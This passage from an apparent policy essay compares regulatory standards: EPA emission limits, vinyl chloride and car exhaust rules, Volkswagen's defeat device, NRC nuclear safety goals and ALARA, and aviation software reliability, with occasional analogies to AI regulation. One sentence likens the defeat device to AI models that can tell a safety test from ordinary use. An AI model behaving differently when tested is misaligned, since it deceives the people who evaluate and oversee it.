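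Suppose that EPA has three test results from each of the five plants, 15 in all, with a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 2 grams. Plants will later prove compliance with the average of three tests. The limit is then:

4 + 2.62 × 2 × √(1/15 + 1/3) ≈ 7.3 grams

The 2.62 is the statistical multiplier for 99% confidence with 15 results. Under the square root, 1/15 accounts for uncertainty about the true average, and 1/3 accounts for the variation in a three-test average. All five plants would now normally pass, though the one that emits 7 grams would do so by a small margin. The other 35 would have to improve, usually within three years.

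The allowance nearly doubles the limit in this example, and it grows when data are scarce. If EPA had only three results with the same average and spread, the multiplier would rise to 6.96 and the limit to about 15.4 grams. An industry could therefore end up with a lax limit just because few measurements had been taken. The courts have accepted an allowance in principle. But in a 2001 case about waste-burning kilns and incinerators, they ruled that the floor must reflect what the best plants actually achieve, and that EPA could not loosen it enough for every plant with the same equipment to comply.

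Within eight years of setting a technology-based limit, EPA must assess the remaining health risk and tighten the limit if the public still lacks an ample margin of safety. It uses the two-step method it developed after Bork's ruling. Congress had reversed the earlier order by putting technology-based limits before the risk assessment, so that plants would already be cleaner while officials argued about acceptable risk. EPA missed many of its deadlines, but by the mid-2000s it had issued limits for more than 150 types of industrial source.

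### A plant that does not exist

A technology-based limit should be achievable because some plants already meet it. But EPA sets a separate limit for each pollutant, and the plants that emit the least of one may be among those that emit the most of another, such as an acid gas.

| Plants | Metal (grams per tonne) | Acid gas (grams per tonne) |
|---|---|---|
| A to E | 2 to 7 | 60 to 90 |
| F to J | 20 to 40 | 10 to 18 |
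| The other 30 | 8 to 60 | 25 to 90 |
| Limit | 7.3 | 20 |

Plants A to E set the limit for the metal but exceed the limit for the gas. Plants F to J set the gas limit but exceed the metal limit, and the other 30 exceed both, so none of the 40 plants complies. Industry groups argued that the law's "best-performing sources" are real plants, and that EPA should rank each plant on its emissions as a whole. The peer ceiling for AI companies can likewise produce a combination of limits that no existing company meets.

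EPA answered that Congress had told it to limit every listed pollutant. To rank whole plants, it would have to decide how much mercury is as bad as a given amount of acid gas, and the law provides no formula for that. A plant with good overall results might also control one pollutant badly, which would weaken the limit for that pollutant. In 2016, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld EPA's pollutant-by-pollutant method in a case that US Sugar and others brought over limits for industrial boilers.

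The method is reasonable when the controls work independently. A plant can usually add a filter for metals and a scrubber for acid gases, even if no competitor has both. The method is harder to defend when one control interferes with another, or when the good results came from a raw material that other plants cannot get. EPA can address some of these cases by setting separate limits for different classes, types and sizes of plant, but it does not have to find one plant that meets every limit before issuing them.

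### Did strictness cause the delay?

Mendeloff used section 112 as evidence for his thesis that overregulation causes underregulation. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar argument in a 1990 essay on the paradoxes of regulation. If a law requires officials to regulate very strictly or not at all, they will often choose not to regulate. Strict rules also take longer to issue, because the agency needs more evidence to defend them and industry has more reason to sue.

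Mendeloff compares one rule a year that cuts exposure by 95% with five rules that each cut it by 50%. If every substance causes 100 deaths a year, the single strict rule prevents 95 and the five looser ones prevent 250. The looser rules may also cost less per life saved, because the last part of a reduction is usually the most expensive. He cites estimates that the cost per cancer death prevented by five workplace rules ranged from under $200,000 for asbestos to $20.2 million for arsenic. The asbestos rule accounted for almost 90% of the deaths prevented.

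His best example is vinyl chloride. EPA took almost three years to set a limit after scientists found that the gas caused cancer in people. David Doniger, who opposed weak regulation and later argued the 1987 case for the Natural Resources Defense Council, attributed the delay to EPA's reluctance either to defy the literal meaning of section 112 or to close the industries involved. Workplace rules also provide some support. In 1981, the only major rule that industry had not challenged in court was a limit on acrylonitrile, which was looser than the strictest feasible level.

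But Mendeloff also lists more ordinary causes. EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, were new agencies with too few qualified staff. They were often unsure about costs and health effects, and they spent time trying to write general policies for all carcinogens. He admits the evidence that strictness led to more deaths is "much weaker" than the theory.

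Politics explains some of the delay. The Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, reports that OSHA pushed through limits on benzene, arsenic and lead in the late 1970s, when unions were influential, but lost momentum after Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election. OSHA's statute stayed the same throughout, so it cannot explain the change. Bingham also attributes delays in workplace regulation to well-financed resistance from industry, long court cases and a lack of urgency among the media and interest groups.

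EPA was also slow when its decisions didn't threaten to close an industry. Under a 1976 law on toxic substances, a government committee recommended chemicals that manufacturers should have to test. By 1981 EPA had dealt with only three of the 42 items on the committee's priority list. EPA also didn't speed up much under section 112 after 1976, when it began reading the section as allowing limits based on the best available technology. That reading should have removed most of its fear of closing factories, although environmental groups did challenge it in court.

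EPA issued far more limits after 1990, once it could base them on what real plants achieved, which fits the thesis. But Congress had also taken the listing decision away from the agency and set deadlines that outsiders could enforce in court. Strictness probably slowed EPA down before then, especially with vinyl chloride, but we cannot tell from the record how much of the improvement came from making the limits achievable and how much from forcing the agency to act.

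## Vinyl chloride and car exhaust limits that industry called impossible

A limit based on what the best plants already achieve may allow harm that industry could have prevented if pushed. The best evidence for setting stricter limits comes from two US rules of the 1970s, one on the vinyl chloride that plastics workers breathed and the other on car exhaust. Companies said they could not comply with either rule, and experts the government had consulted largely agreed.

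### One part per million

In January 1974, B.F. Goodrich reported that three workers from its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a cancer that strikes at most 20 to 30 Americans a year. All three had worked with vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. The legal workplace limit was then 500 parts per million (ppm). OSHA cut it to 50 ppm in April. Four days later, a laboratory reported early results from an industry-funded study that found the same cancer in mice exposed to 50 ppm. In May, OSHA proposed to allow no detectable amount.

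Industry had already said that it could go no lower than 50 ppm. In March a chemical manufacturers' group had called anything stricter "simply a requirement for liquidation of a major industry", according to the Cry Wolf Project, an advocacy site. At hearings in June a vice-president of Tenneco, a large producer, called the new proposal "unrealistic and impossible". *Vinyl Chloride Coasts On Safety Seen High* (Rolman, 1974) reported his estimate that meeting even a limit five times as high would take two to three years and cost at least $10 million. The industry also predicted that 2.2 million jobs would be lost if companies had to stop making vinyl products.

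The government's own consultant, Foster D. Snell, was nearly as pessimistic. It doubted that plants making vinyl chloride could get average levels below 2 to 5 ppm, or that PVC plants could get below 10 to 15 ppm. It estimated that the price of vinyl chloride would rise by about 4% if the plants making it had to reach 2 to 5 ppm, but by about 72% if they had to reach the no-detectable level.

In October OSHA set the limit at 1 ppm, averaged over eight hours. It conceded that it had no evidence that any plant had reached this level, and predicted only that plants would in time reach it "for most job classifications most of the time". Where engineering couldn't meet the limit, employers had to get as close as they could and give workers respirators.

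The manufacturers sued, and the Second Circuit ruled against them in *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975). The court held that OSHA could require technology that nobody had yet developed, and wrote that the companies "simply need more faith in their own technological potentialities". It noted that companies had also called 50 ppm impossible, then made vast improvements within weeks. Goodrich had cut average levels at several PVC plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm in about half a year.

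The Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* said that the court dealt "almost cursorily" with whether industry could meet the limit. But the court did not need to be sure that engineers would reach 1 ppm, because respirators could protect workers where vinyl chloride levels stayed above it. The court added that companies unable to comply for reasons beyond their control could ask OSHA to amend the rule.

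The makers of vinyl chloride and the makers of PVC both complied within 18 months, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a study for Congress. They mostly did what OSHA had expected: they stopped leaks, improved ventilation, redesigned reactors and automated. Within a year, an unforeseen "stripping" process also reached the market, which made PVC production more efficient and reduced workers' exposure. Compliance cost $228 million to $278 million, about a quarter of the $1 billion the government's consultant had forecast. The industry lost a little production capacity but showed few signs of financial strain.

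Jerome Heckman, a lawyer who fought the rule for the plastics industry, later defended its predictions. He pointed out that the industry had been objecting to a harsher proposal, which OSHA softened by replacing "no detectable level" with 1 ppm and allowing light cartridge masks instead of breathing equipment with long air hoses. (A Tenneco worker had died after falling from a ladder because of such a hose.) In *Regulatory Status of Polyvinyl Chloride, 1980*, Heckman (1981) thought the industry might have had to shut down without these changes. This is a fair point about the most extreme forecasts, but he also recalled that the lowest limit the industry had said it could live with was 10 ppm, ten times the level it then reached.

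### How far to trust a cost forecast

The Office of Technology Assessment compared forecasts with results for eight OSHA rules. OSHA also greatly overestimated the cost of its 1978 cotton dust limit, expecting textile manufacturers to spend $280 million a year when they actually spent about $83 million. Its estimate mainly covered filters and enclosures for old machines, but many companies, under pressure from foreign competitors, replaced the machines with faster ones that also produced less dust. When OSHA limited formaldehyde in 1987, it assumed that metal foundries would install ventilation, but most switched to resins that contained less of the chemical.

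In each case the forecasters had based their cost estimates on existing equipment. OSHA had a good reason to do this, since it had to persuade judges that a rule was feasible, and relying on existing equipment was the safest way to do so. *Not Too Costly, After All* (2004) argues that federal agencies frequently overestimate the cost of their own rules, partly because they assume that technology will not improve.

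But low spending can also mean that companies did not comply. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for airborne lead from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50. It gave lead-recycling smelters five years to comply, and counted partly on a new type of furnace and a chemical process that was still in development. The only US recycling smelter with the new furnace went bankrupt in the mid-1980s, and the chemical process was still "on the horizon" in 1994. By then the smelters had invested at most $20 million, compared with a forecast of $150 million in the same year's dollars, and most of them still exceeded the old limit of 200 micrograms.

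Respirators had protected vinyl chloride workers while engineers improved the plants, but the smelters used them in place of most improvements. The lead rule reduced exposure somewhat, though the Office of Technology Assessment expected that the industry, at its current pace, would need decades to reach the limit.

OSHA could be too optimistic in other ways. In 1988 it tried to relax an existing restriction by allowing factories to use presses that start automatically when a sensor detects that the worker's hands are clear. These presses had improved safety and productivity in Europe, but OSHA required an outside organisation to certify each installation. Six years later hardly any US factory had adopted the technology, largely because the certification requirement came close to a de facto ban.

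These eight rules are too few, and too weighted towards controversial cases, to give a reliable average error. But they suggest checking which method of compliance a forecast is based on, because an estimate based on adding equipment to old plants is a poor guide to what happens if companies change the process or the material.

### Ninety per cent cleaner cars by 1975

In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for conspiring to delay emission controls. The next year, Congress required 1975 models to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) than 1970 models, with a similar cut in nitrogen oxides due a year later. Lawmakers knew that the necessary technology did not yet exist, according to *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, published by MECA, the trade association of emission-control manufacturers.

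The law let a carmaker ask EPA for one extra year, which EPA could grant only if four conditions held:

- The delay was essential to the public interest.
- The company had made every good-faith effort to comply.
- The company had shown that effective technology was not available in time.
- Neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor other information showed that it was.

Five companies applied in 1972, and EPA refused them all. The evidence covered about 500 test cars, only one of which had met the limits. None had done so over 50,000 miles, the distance for which the limits applied. EPA therefore had to predict how the cars would perform, using the formula:

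emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

For Ford's hydrocarbon emissions, EPA used a deterioration factor of 0.8, which meant that the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. Suppose a car emits 0.3 grams per mile at 4,000 miles. EPA's factor gives 0.24 grams at 50,000 miles, below the limit of 0.41, but the Academy's gives 0.75, nearly double the limit. EPA never explained why it expected no deterioration. General Motors had mostly tested a different kind of catalyst, so for that company EPA calculated the emissions of a hypothetical car fitted with a catalyst tested mainly on Fords.

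In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit told EPA to reconsider. The companies had met their burden by presenting real tests that showed failure, and EPA could overcome those tests only by showing that its predictions were reliable.

The judges also considered whether wrongly refusing the delay would do more damage than wrongly granting it. An EPA official had argued that the agency should refuse if in doubt, because it could relax the limits later if nobody met them. The court thought this would be unfair to Ford, which seemed to be ahead. It expected that the government would not shut down an industry that supported about one in seven American jobs, and that EPA would probably relax the limits if one of the three big companies failed to meet them. By then, Ford would have equipped its factories to build cleaner cars, which would drive less well than those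 its rivals could build under the relaxed limits. Ford could therefore lose money to companies that had counted on the limits being relaxed.

A year's delay, by contrast, would do little harm to air quality, since 1974 models already emitted 80% less hydrocarbon than cars without controls. The court thought that an honest "safety valve" would make the final limits easier to enforce firmly. It also agreed with EPA that the industry could comply by selling fewer kinds of car, as long as it still met basic demand.

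EPA granted the extra year in April 1973 but attached interim limits (Senate Committee on Public Works, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension*, 1973). EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, worried that fitting catalytic converters to every car at once would cause shortages and defects, so he set limits that would require them on all new passenger cars only in California, which had about a tenth of US sales. He wanted each manufacturer to learn to mass-produce converters. Most cars elsewhere could meet the interim limits without converters.

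| Grams per mile | No controls | 1975 interim limit, most states | 1975 interim limit, California | Target under the 1970 law | Model year the target took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 8.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 87 | 15 | 9.0 | 3.4 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1994 |

The one-year delay grew to several years. In June 1974 Congress froze the limits for 1975 and 1976 models (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). A year later President Gerald Ford asked Congress to keep the existing limits until 1981, citing fuel economy and possible health risks from the converters (White House, 1975). In 1977 Congress rewrote the timetable and relaxed the target for nitrogen oxides, which it did not restore until 1990. The hydrocarbon target took effect five years late, the carbon monoxide target six and the nitrogen oxides target 18.

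Even so, catalytic converters on 1975 models had achieved 83% of the final goal, according to a statement in the Congressional Record that year. Carmakers could not have done this alone, because lead in petrol ruins a catalyst. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* notes that EPA had to require unleaded petrol for the new cars.

### Did the limits cause the inventions?

The main technology used to meet each rule built on earlier work. The engineer Eugene Houdry had patented a catalytic converter for cars in the 1950s, and by 1972 catalyst and reactor manufacturers had run 116 test cars of their own. The vinyl chloride plants mostly used ordinary engineering. In the cotton mills, foreign competition drove much of the modernisation that cut the dust.

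Some scholars credit the way officials carried out such rules more than the limits themselves. In *Experiments in technology forcing*, Gerard and Lave (2007) compare the exhaust limits with a 1969 federal airbag mandate and argue that implementation strongly affected whether new technology developed and spread. Airbags did not become compulsory in all new US cars until the 1998 model year. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* examines how EPA's hearings and technical assessments produced knowledge about emission controls. The settlement of the 1969 lawsuit had forbidden carmakers to share their research, so nobody knew the full range of what was possible. On this account, EPA's power to grant or refuse a delay was useful partly because it made the companies' data public.

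Plastics companies faced other pressures to clean up. In 1973 the FDA proposed to ban PVC liquor bottles because vinyl chloride was leaching into the drink, which gave manufacturers a commercial reason to remove leftover vinyl chloride from the plastic. Heckman reports that they eventually reduced the amount in bottle walls by a factor of nearly one million. In 1976 the EPA set the limit on factory emissions that was the subject of the 1987 ruling.

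But the companies had left known improvements unused for years when no rule required them. Dow Chemical recommended a limit of 50 ppm for vinyl chloride in 1961, but the industry kept its limit at 500 ppm until workers died. A cabinet secretary told Congress in 1967 that emission control had "tended to meander along until some sort of regulation took it by the hand". The limits clearly made companies adopt better technology sooner. There is weaker evidence that they led anyone to invent it, and the best example is the stripping process.

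### Volkswagen's defeat device

By 2009 the US standard for nitrogen oxides from new cars was 0.07 grams per mile, less than a fifth of the 1970 target. Volkswagen advertised its new diesel cars as clean, and they passed the official laboratory test. Their software, of a kind regulators call a defeat device, recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. It turned the emission controls fully on during the test and down on the road.

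In September 2015 EPA accused Volkswagen of installing the device in nearly 500,000 diesel cars sold in the United States since the 2009 model year. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Forty times the limit would be about 2.8 grams per mile, close to the 3.5 grams emitted by a car with no controls. Volkswagen then said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

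When Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017, it admitted that supervisors had realised in 2006 that they could not design a diesel that would both meet the coming US limit and attract enough buyers. The limit was achievable, however. West Virginia University researchers tested three diesel cars on the road and reported in 2014 that two Volkswagens exceeded the limit by 5 to 35 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen was closer to a working solution than the carmakers of 1970 had been, but not at a price or level of convenience it was willing to offer.

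The gap between the standard and existing technology therefore doesn't explain the cheating, but it helps explain why the vinyl chloride plants did better than the smelters. The plastics companies could make progress with existing methods, as Anthropic could when it built its ASL-3 protections against jailbreaks, while the smelters needed an unproven furnace and process.

Volkswagen also lacked an option that carmakers had in 1972, when they could openly apply for another year but had to give EPA their test results to get it. The later limits took effect gradually, but a large company whose engine was not ready could not get a comparable suspension. Volkswagen could still have bought better equipment or kept the diesels off the US market, and a legal delay might only have postponed that choice. The option to apply for a delay did not keep every carmaker honest in the 1970s either. In 1974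 Volkswagen paid $120,000 to settle a complaint that it had failed to disclose devices affecting emissions on some of its 1973 models.

The two rules differed most clearly in what the regulator measured. OSHA required employers to measure vinyl chloride in the air at work, so a plant could pass only by cleaning that air or keeping the gas out of workers' lungs. EPA certified cars on a fixed laboratory routine that software could recognise, much as some AI models can now distinguish a safety test from ordinary use. The West Virginia researchers found the discrepancy using only portable equipment on ordinary roads. After the scandal, EPA added tests that manufacturers could not predict, and from 2017 the European Union required road tests for new types of car.

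Measuring emissions under real conditions would not have been enough to make Volkswagen comply. Most of the lead smelters stayed over their limit for more than a decade, even though the excess was never hidden. But OSHA knew the smelters were not complying, while EPA approved Volkswagen's diesels as clean for six years.

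## US nuclear power and the charge of regulation as a ban

Lead smelters kept running for years while breaking their limit, but nobody can run a reactor in the United States without a licence. Strict safety rules could therefore stop the nuclear industry, and many people think they did. President Donald Trump made this charge in his May 2025 executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Between 1954 and 1978, the country authorised 133 civilian reactors that were later completed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has authorised far fewer since then, and only two of those have entered commercial operation. Trump blamed the agency for trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without enough regard for the cost.

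Companies could satisfy the rules, so the rules were not strictly a de facto ban. The country had 94 commercial reactors in operation in March 2026, according to *How The U.S. Is Removing Regulatory Hurdles To Increase Nuclear Power* (Fletcher, 2026). In 2012 the NRC licensed four large new reactors. Two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, now produce power. The owners of the other two, at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, abandoned them half-built in 2017, after costs soared and the main contractor went bankrupt. In 2026 the NRC issued at least three construction permits for advanced reactors. It is harder to determine whether safety rules made reactors so expensive that hardly anyone would pay for one.

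### The 1986 safety goals

In 1986 the NRC adopted two numerical goals, which it restated in a later policy paper. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people in the wider area, the risk of dying from a cancer caused by the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer. Americans have roughly a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal is about 5 in 10 million a year.

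Nobody can observe a risk that small, so the NRC uses two stand-ins that engineers can calculate. A reactor should suffer core damage no more than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large, early release of radioactivity no more than once in 100,000 years. Suppose that such a release would kill a typical neighbour with a probability of 3%. The yearly risk is then:

1/100,000 × 0.03 = 3 in 10 million

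This is within the goal. The yearly risk of dying from cancer is about 2 in 1,000, so the goal for cancer is 2 in a million. If core damage gave each neighbour a 0.4% chance of a fatal cancer, the same core damage figure would mean a yearly risk of 4 in 10 million, which is also within the goal.

These goals allow some remote risks. If all 94 reactors only just met the core damage figure, the country could expect about one core damage accident a century. The goals are also not binding. They have mainly influenced how the NRC decides whether a safety improvement is worth requiring at existing plants. People who want AI companies to adopt nuclear-style risk limits sometimes overlook this.

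To show that a plant meets the goals, engineers estimate how often each piece of equipment will fail and combine the results. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has long criticised the NRC, argued in an older report that such calculations are unreliable. It cited two Tennessee plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which have the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times more likely to have an accident than Sequoyah, then revised this to twice as likely.

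Because the figure can change so much on recalculation, it is weak proof of safety, but for the same reason the goals probably did not stop anyone from building. Westinghouse, which designed the new Vogtle reactors, calculates that a reactor of that design would suffer core damage less than once in a million years, at least 100 times better than the goal.

### As low as reasonably achievable

The rule critics blame most often concerns routine radiation. US regulations limit a worker's dose to 5 rem a year and a member of the public's to 0.1 rem, about ten times the dose from a chest X-ray. Even below those limits, plants, hospitals and laboratories must keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable", a duty known as ALARA.

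ALARA is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that even the smallest dose carries some risk. Congress had faced a similar problem with carcinogens in food, and banned them as additives. Radiation regulators instead required reasonable effort, which is more workable but doesn't specify when a company has done enough. Companies must consider costs and the state of technology, but the regulations don't set how much they should spend to avoid a given dose. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Will Politics Put More People's Health at Risk from Radiation Exposure?*, which defends the principle, concedes that "reasonably achievable" has no legal definition.

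In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to drop ALARA, explaining that a company complies if it takes reasonable measures, even if its doses are not the lowest possible. In a proposal published in July 2026, the NRC stood by that description but said companies had gradually come to believe they should use any available means of reducing doses, however small the reduction. The agency publishes a dollar value for each unit of dose avoided, and companies generally set their own benchmarks well above it. The NRC thinks the threat of enforcement encourages this.

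British law imposes a similar duty with a clearer limit. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The employer may refuse a measure only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

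Suppose new shielding would cost $250,000 and spare a plant's workers a combined 20 rem over its lifetime. If the regulator values each rem at $5,000, the benefit is $100,000, and an ordinary cost-benefit test rejects the shielding. Under the British test, if gross disproportion begins at three times the benefit, the company has to install the shielding because it costs less than $300,000. Under the habit the NRC describes, a company might install it even at $1 million because it is available. The British test favours safety more than a cost-benefit test does, but the company can still calculate the most it has to spend.

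### Whether the duty grows with the industry's income

Some critics make a stronger claim, that ALARA prevents nuclear power from ever becoming cheap. Suppose electricity costs $50 per megawatt-hour from a nuclear plant and $60 from a gas plant. If "reasonable" means affordable, the regulator can add safety measures costing up to $10 per megawatt-hour before the nuclear plant loses its advantage. If gas power then rises to $80, or engineers cut the cost of nuclear power to $40, the regulator can require more. Any saving would go into further safety work until nuclear power cost as much as its competitor.

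This happens only if the regulator judges a measure by the company's ability to pay. If the regulator instead compares the measure's cost with the radiation dose it avoids, the $250,000 shielding fails the cost-benefit test whatever the price of gas. British guidance tells inspectors to ignore whether a company can afford a measure, so higher profits alone don't tighten the British duty, though cheaper equipment can. The US definition refers to the economics of improvements in relation to both technology and public benefit, so it doesn't plainly require richer companies to do more.

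The NRC's account supports a weaker version of the claim, in which precautions accumulate as engineers invent them. But the sums seem small. The agency estimates that its whole July proposal, which also relaxes other radiation rules, would save industry about $9.53 million a year. Even if all of this went to the 94 reactors, each would save only about $100,000 a year, whereas a new one costs billions to build. The estimate leaves out benefits the NRC could not quantify, possibly including cheaper designs for new plants. Still, ALARA alone seems unlikely to have made American reactors unaffordable.

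### Why American reactors became expensive

American nuclear plants became more expensive as the country built more of them, although construction costs usually fall with experience. Van Doren's *Nuclear Power*, a review of research on 107 US plants, reports that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. The Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) study he reviewed, *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, also found that later plants of a given design cost more than the first one, which MIT News described as one of the study's surprises.

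The researchers attributed more than half of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987 to "soft" factors outside the reactor hardware, such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the heavy shell meant to hold in radioactivity after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulations explained only part of that increase. Crews were also putting materials in place more slowly, and at recent plants their productivity was as little as one-thirteenth of what the industry had expected.

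These findings don't show exactly how much of the increase safety rules caused. The "soft" costs that made up more than half of the rise can include costs of regulation. Some supervisors, for example, are there to check and document work to nuclear quality standards. And when the NRC changes a requirement halfway through construction, workers may stand idle or redo what they have finished, which is recorded as low productivity. Safety rules probably caused a substantial part of the increase, but the study doesn't show that they caused all of it, or clearly show that they caused most of it.

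Changing the rules during construction may have done more damage than their strictness. After a Pennsylvania reactor partly melted in the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, the NRC ordered new safety measures at plants that were already running or under construction. A company can budget for a strict rule if it knows the rule before construction starts. Trump's order addresses this problem by telling the NRC to set stringent conditions on when it can require design changes after construction has begun.

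Delay was especially expensive when interest rates were high. Suppose a plant costs $6 billion before interest, and its owner borrows the money in equal yearly amounts. If construction takes six years and the interest rate is 5%, the debt at completion is about $6.8 billion. If it takes twelve years at 10%, the debt is about $10.7 billion. Regulators can cause such delays, but so can poor planning, and neither regulators nor planners control the interest rate.

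Utilities also needed fewer power stations than they had expected. US electricity demand had been growing by about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis, and afterwards it grew less than half as fast. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. New orders had stopped before Three Mile Island, so the rules that followed the accident cannot have caused the collapse in orders, although they made the surviving projects more expensive. Regulators had also been tightening requirements earlier in the 1970s, so regulation may still have contributed to the collapse.

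Other countries built similar reactors for less. During France's main building programme, when a single state-owned utility ordered long series of standard designs, costs rose much more slowly than in the United States. In South Korea, costs fell as the same companies built one plant after another. Both countries started from American designs and had their own safety regulators, so safety regulation doesn't inevitably make reactors as expensive as America's.

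The comparison has limits. South Korea's figures come largely from its own industry, and in 2012 the country discovered that suppliers had forged quality certificates for thousands of reactor parts, so some of its compliance had existed only on paper. France later lost its advantage. Its Flamanville 3 reactor took 17 years to reach the grid and cost about four times its original budget. The builders were out of practice but were also building a more complicated design with extra safety features, so Flamanville doesn't separate the two explanations either.

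### The attempt to replace ALARA

Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and the linear no-threshold model, which he said lacked a sound scientific basis. The agency accepted only part of this. It found no alternative model ready for use and called the linear one the most appropriate available. It also rejected setting a limit below which radiation would count as harmless. It cited an analysis suggesting that a safe threshold for cancer, if one exists, is no higher than 1 rem, far below the 5 rem that workers may receive in a year.

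Under the proposal, the NRC would keep the main dose limits but replace ALARA with a "graded approach", which requires specific precautions once doses pass specific levels. For example, companies must train workers who are likely to receive more than 0.1 rem a year, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The NRC would still assume that small doses carry some risk, but would no longer require companies to keep reducing them.

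Supporters say companies need to know when they have done enough. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) quotes Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, calling ALARA a "moving target". The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the industry's main complaint is that "reasonable" is subjective. The NRC adds that excessive caution about tiny doses may do more harm than the radiation if it discourages nuclear power.

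Precautions can also endanger the people they are meant to protect. Kathryn Higley, who heads a scientific council on radiation protection, told McDermott about workers who wear full protective suits and respirators against airborne radioactivity. The equipment slows them down and can cause heat stress, which may hurt them more than a low dose of radiation would.

Higley nevertheless has doubts about the proposal. International experts recommend that workers receive no more than 2 rem a year on average, and the NRC declined to adopt that limit partly because actual doses were already lower. ALARA helped keep them low. Higley thinks that if the agency drops it, the United States may need the stricter international limit.

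Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists wants the NRC to improve ALARA. He says it already allows trade-offs, and that its opponents wrongly think it requires the lowest possible dose at any cost. He also objects to a separate change that would raise a limit on radioactive emissions from 10 to 25 millirem a year. Katy Huff, a former senior official in the US Department of Energy, had expected the NRC to define "reasonable" rather than abandon the principle. The NRC considered a clarification but decided that it would not fix the problem for long.

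The NRC expects doses to stay far below the limits because work in areas of high radiation is slow and expensive. It also says existing companies could keep their present programmes, but if they all do, the change will save them little. Large savings would mean that companies had dropped some precautions, and the effect on safety would depend on whether those precautions were useful.

### Faster decisions under the same standards

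The order also requires the NRC to decide on any application for a new reactor within 18 months, whereas past reviews could take five years, as Fletcher notes. It caps the hourly fees the agency charges applicants as well. In October 2026 the NRC completed a rule that makes it easier for applicants to rely on earlier government approvals of demonstration reactors. Applicants must still show that the commercial version meets the NRC's requirements and identify any differences that affect safety.

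A second rule is meant to shorten the hearings at which opponents contest a licence. These often took years, but the NRC now aims to finish most within about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). Hearings will begin while staff are still reviewing the application, and the licensing standards stay the same. In November the agency announced that its independent committee of safety experts would focus on new designs and other significant safety issues (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)).

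Much of the overhaul is unfinished. A separate proposal to rewrite reactor licensing runs to 553 pages (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). The order set a November 2026 deadline for all the final rules, but in September the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the work would continue "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

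Faster licensing has support beyond the White House. In September a House committee unanimously approved six bills on nuclear regulation, including hearings and NRC staffing. Finan (2026) argues in *Nuclear Regulatory Reform Beyond the Permitting Bill* that such reforms will last only if they preserve safety oversight and public confidence. The order may make that harder because it also directs the NRC to cut staff, although it allows the teams that license new reactors to grow.

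Quicker decisions should reduce the cost of waiting for a licence, and fewer changes during construction should reduce rework. Both will help less with slow work on site, which was a large part of the problem at recent plants. The owners of the Summer reactors already had their licences when they abandoned the project.

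## Aircraft software and self-driving cars with failure rates too low to test

The nuclear industry's method of combining equipment failure rates also works for aircraft hardware, but not for software, which has no parts that wear out. A program fails because its designers made a mistake, and the mistake may have no effect until a rare combination of inputs triggers it. Aircraft software may therefore be as safe as the regulator requires without anyone being able to show it.

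### One failure in a billion hours

US rules require manufacturers to design airliner systems so that a catastrophic failure, one that would normally destroy the aircraft, is "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines this phrase in its guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), as an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less, for each such failure.

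The one-in-a-billion figure dates back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faulty systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours. Adding up every hazard to check this total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the risk equally among them, which allowed each failure less than once in a billion flight hours.

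The computer scientists Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculated in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of suffering a given failure at least once in 30 years. Since an aircraft has many critical systems, they did not think the target unreasonable.

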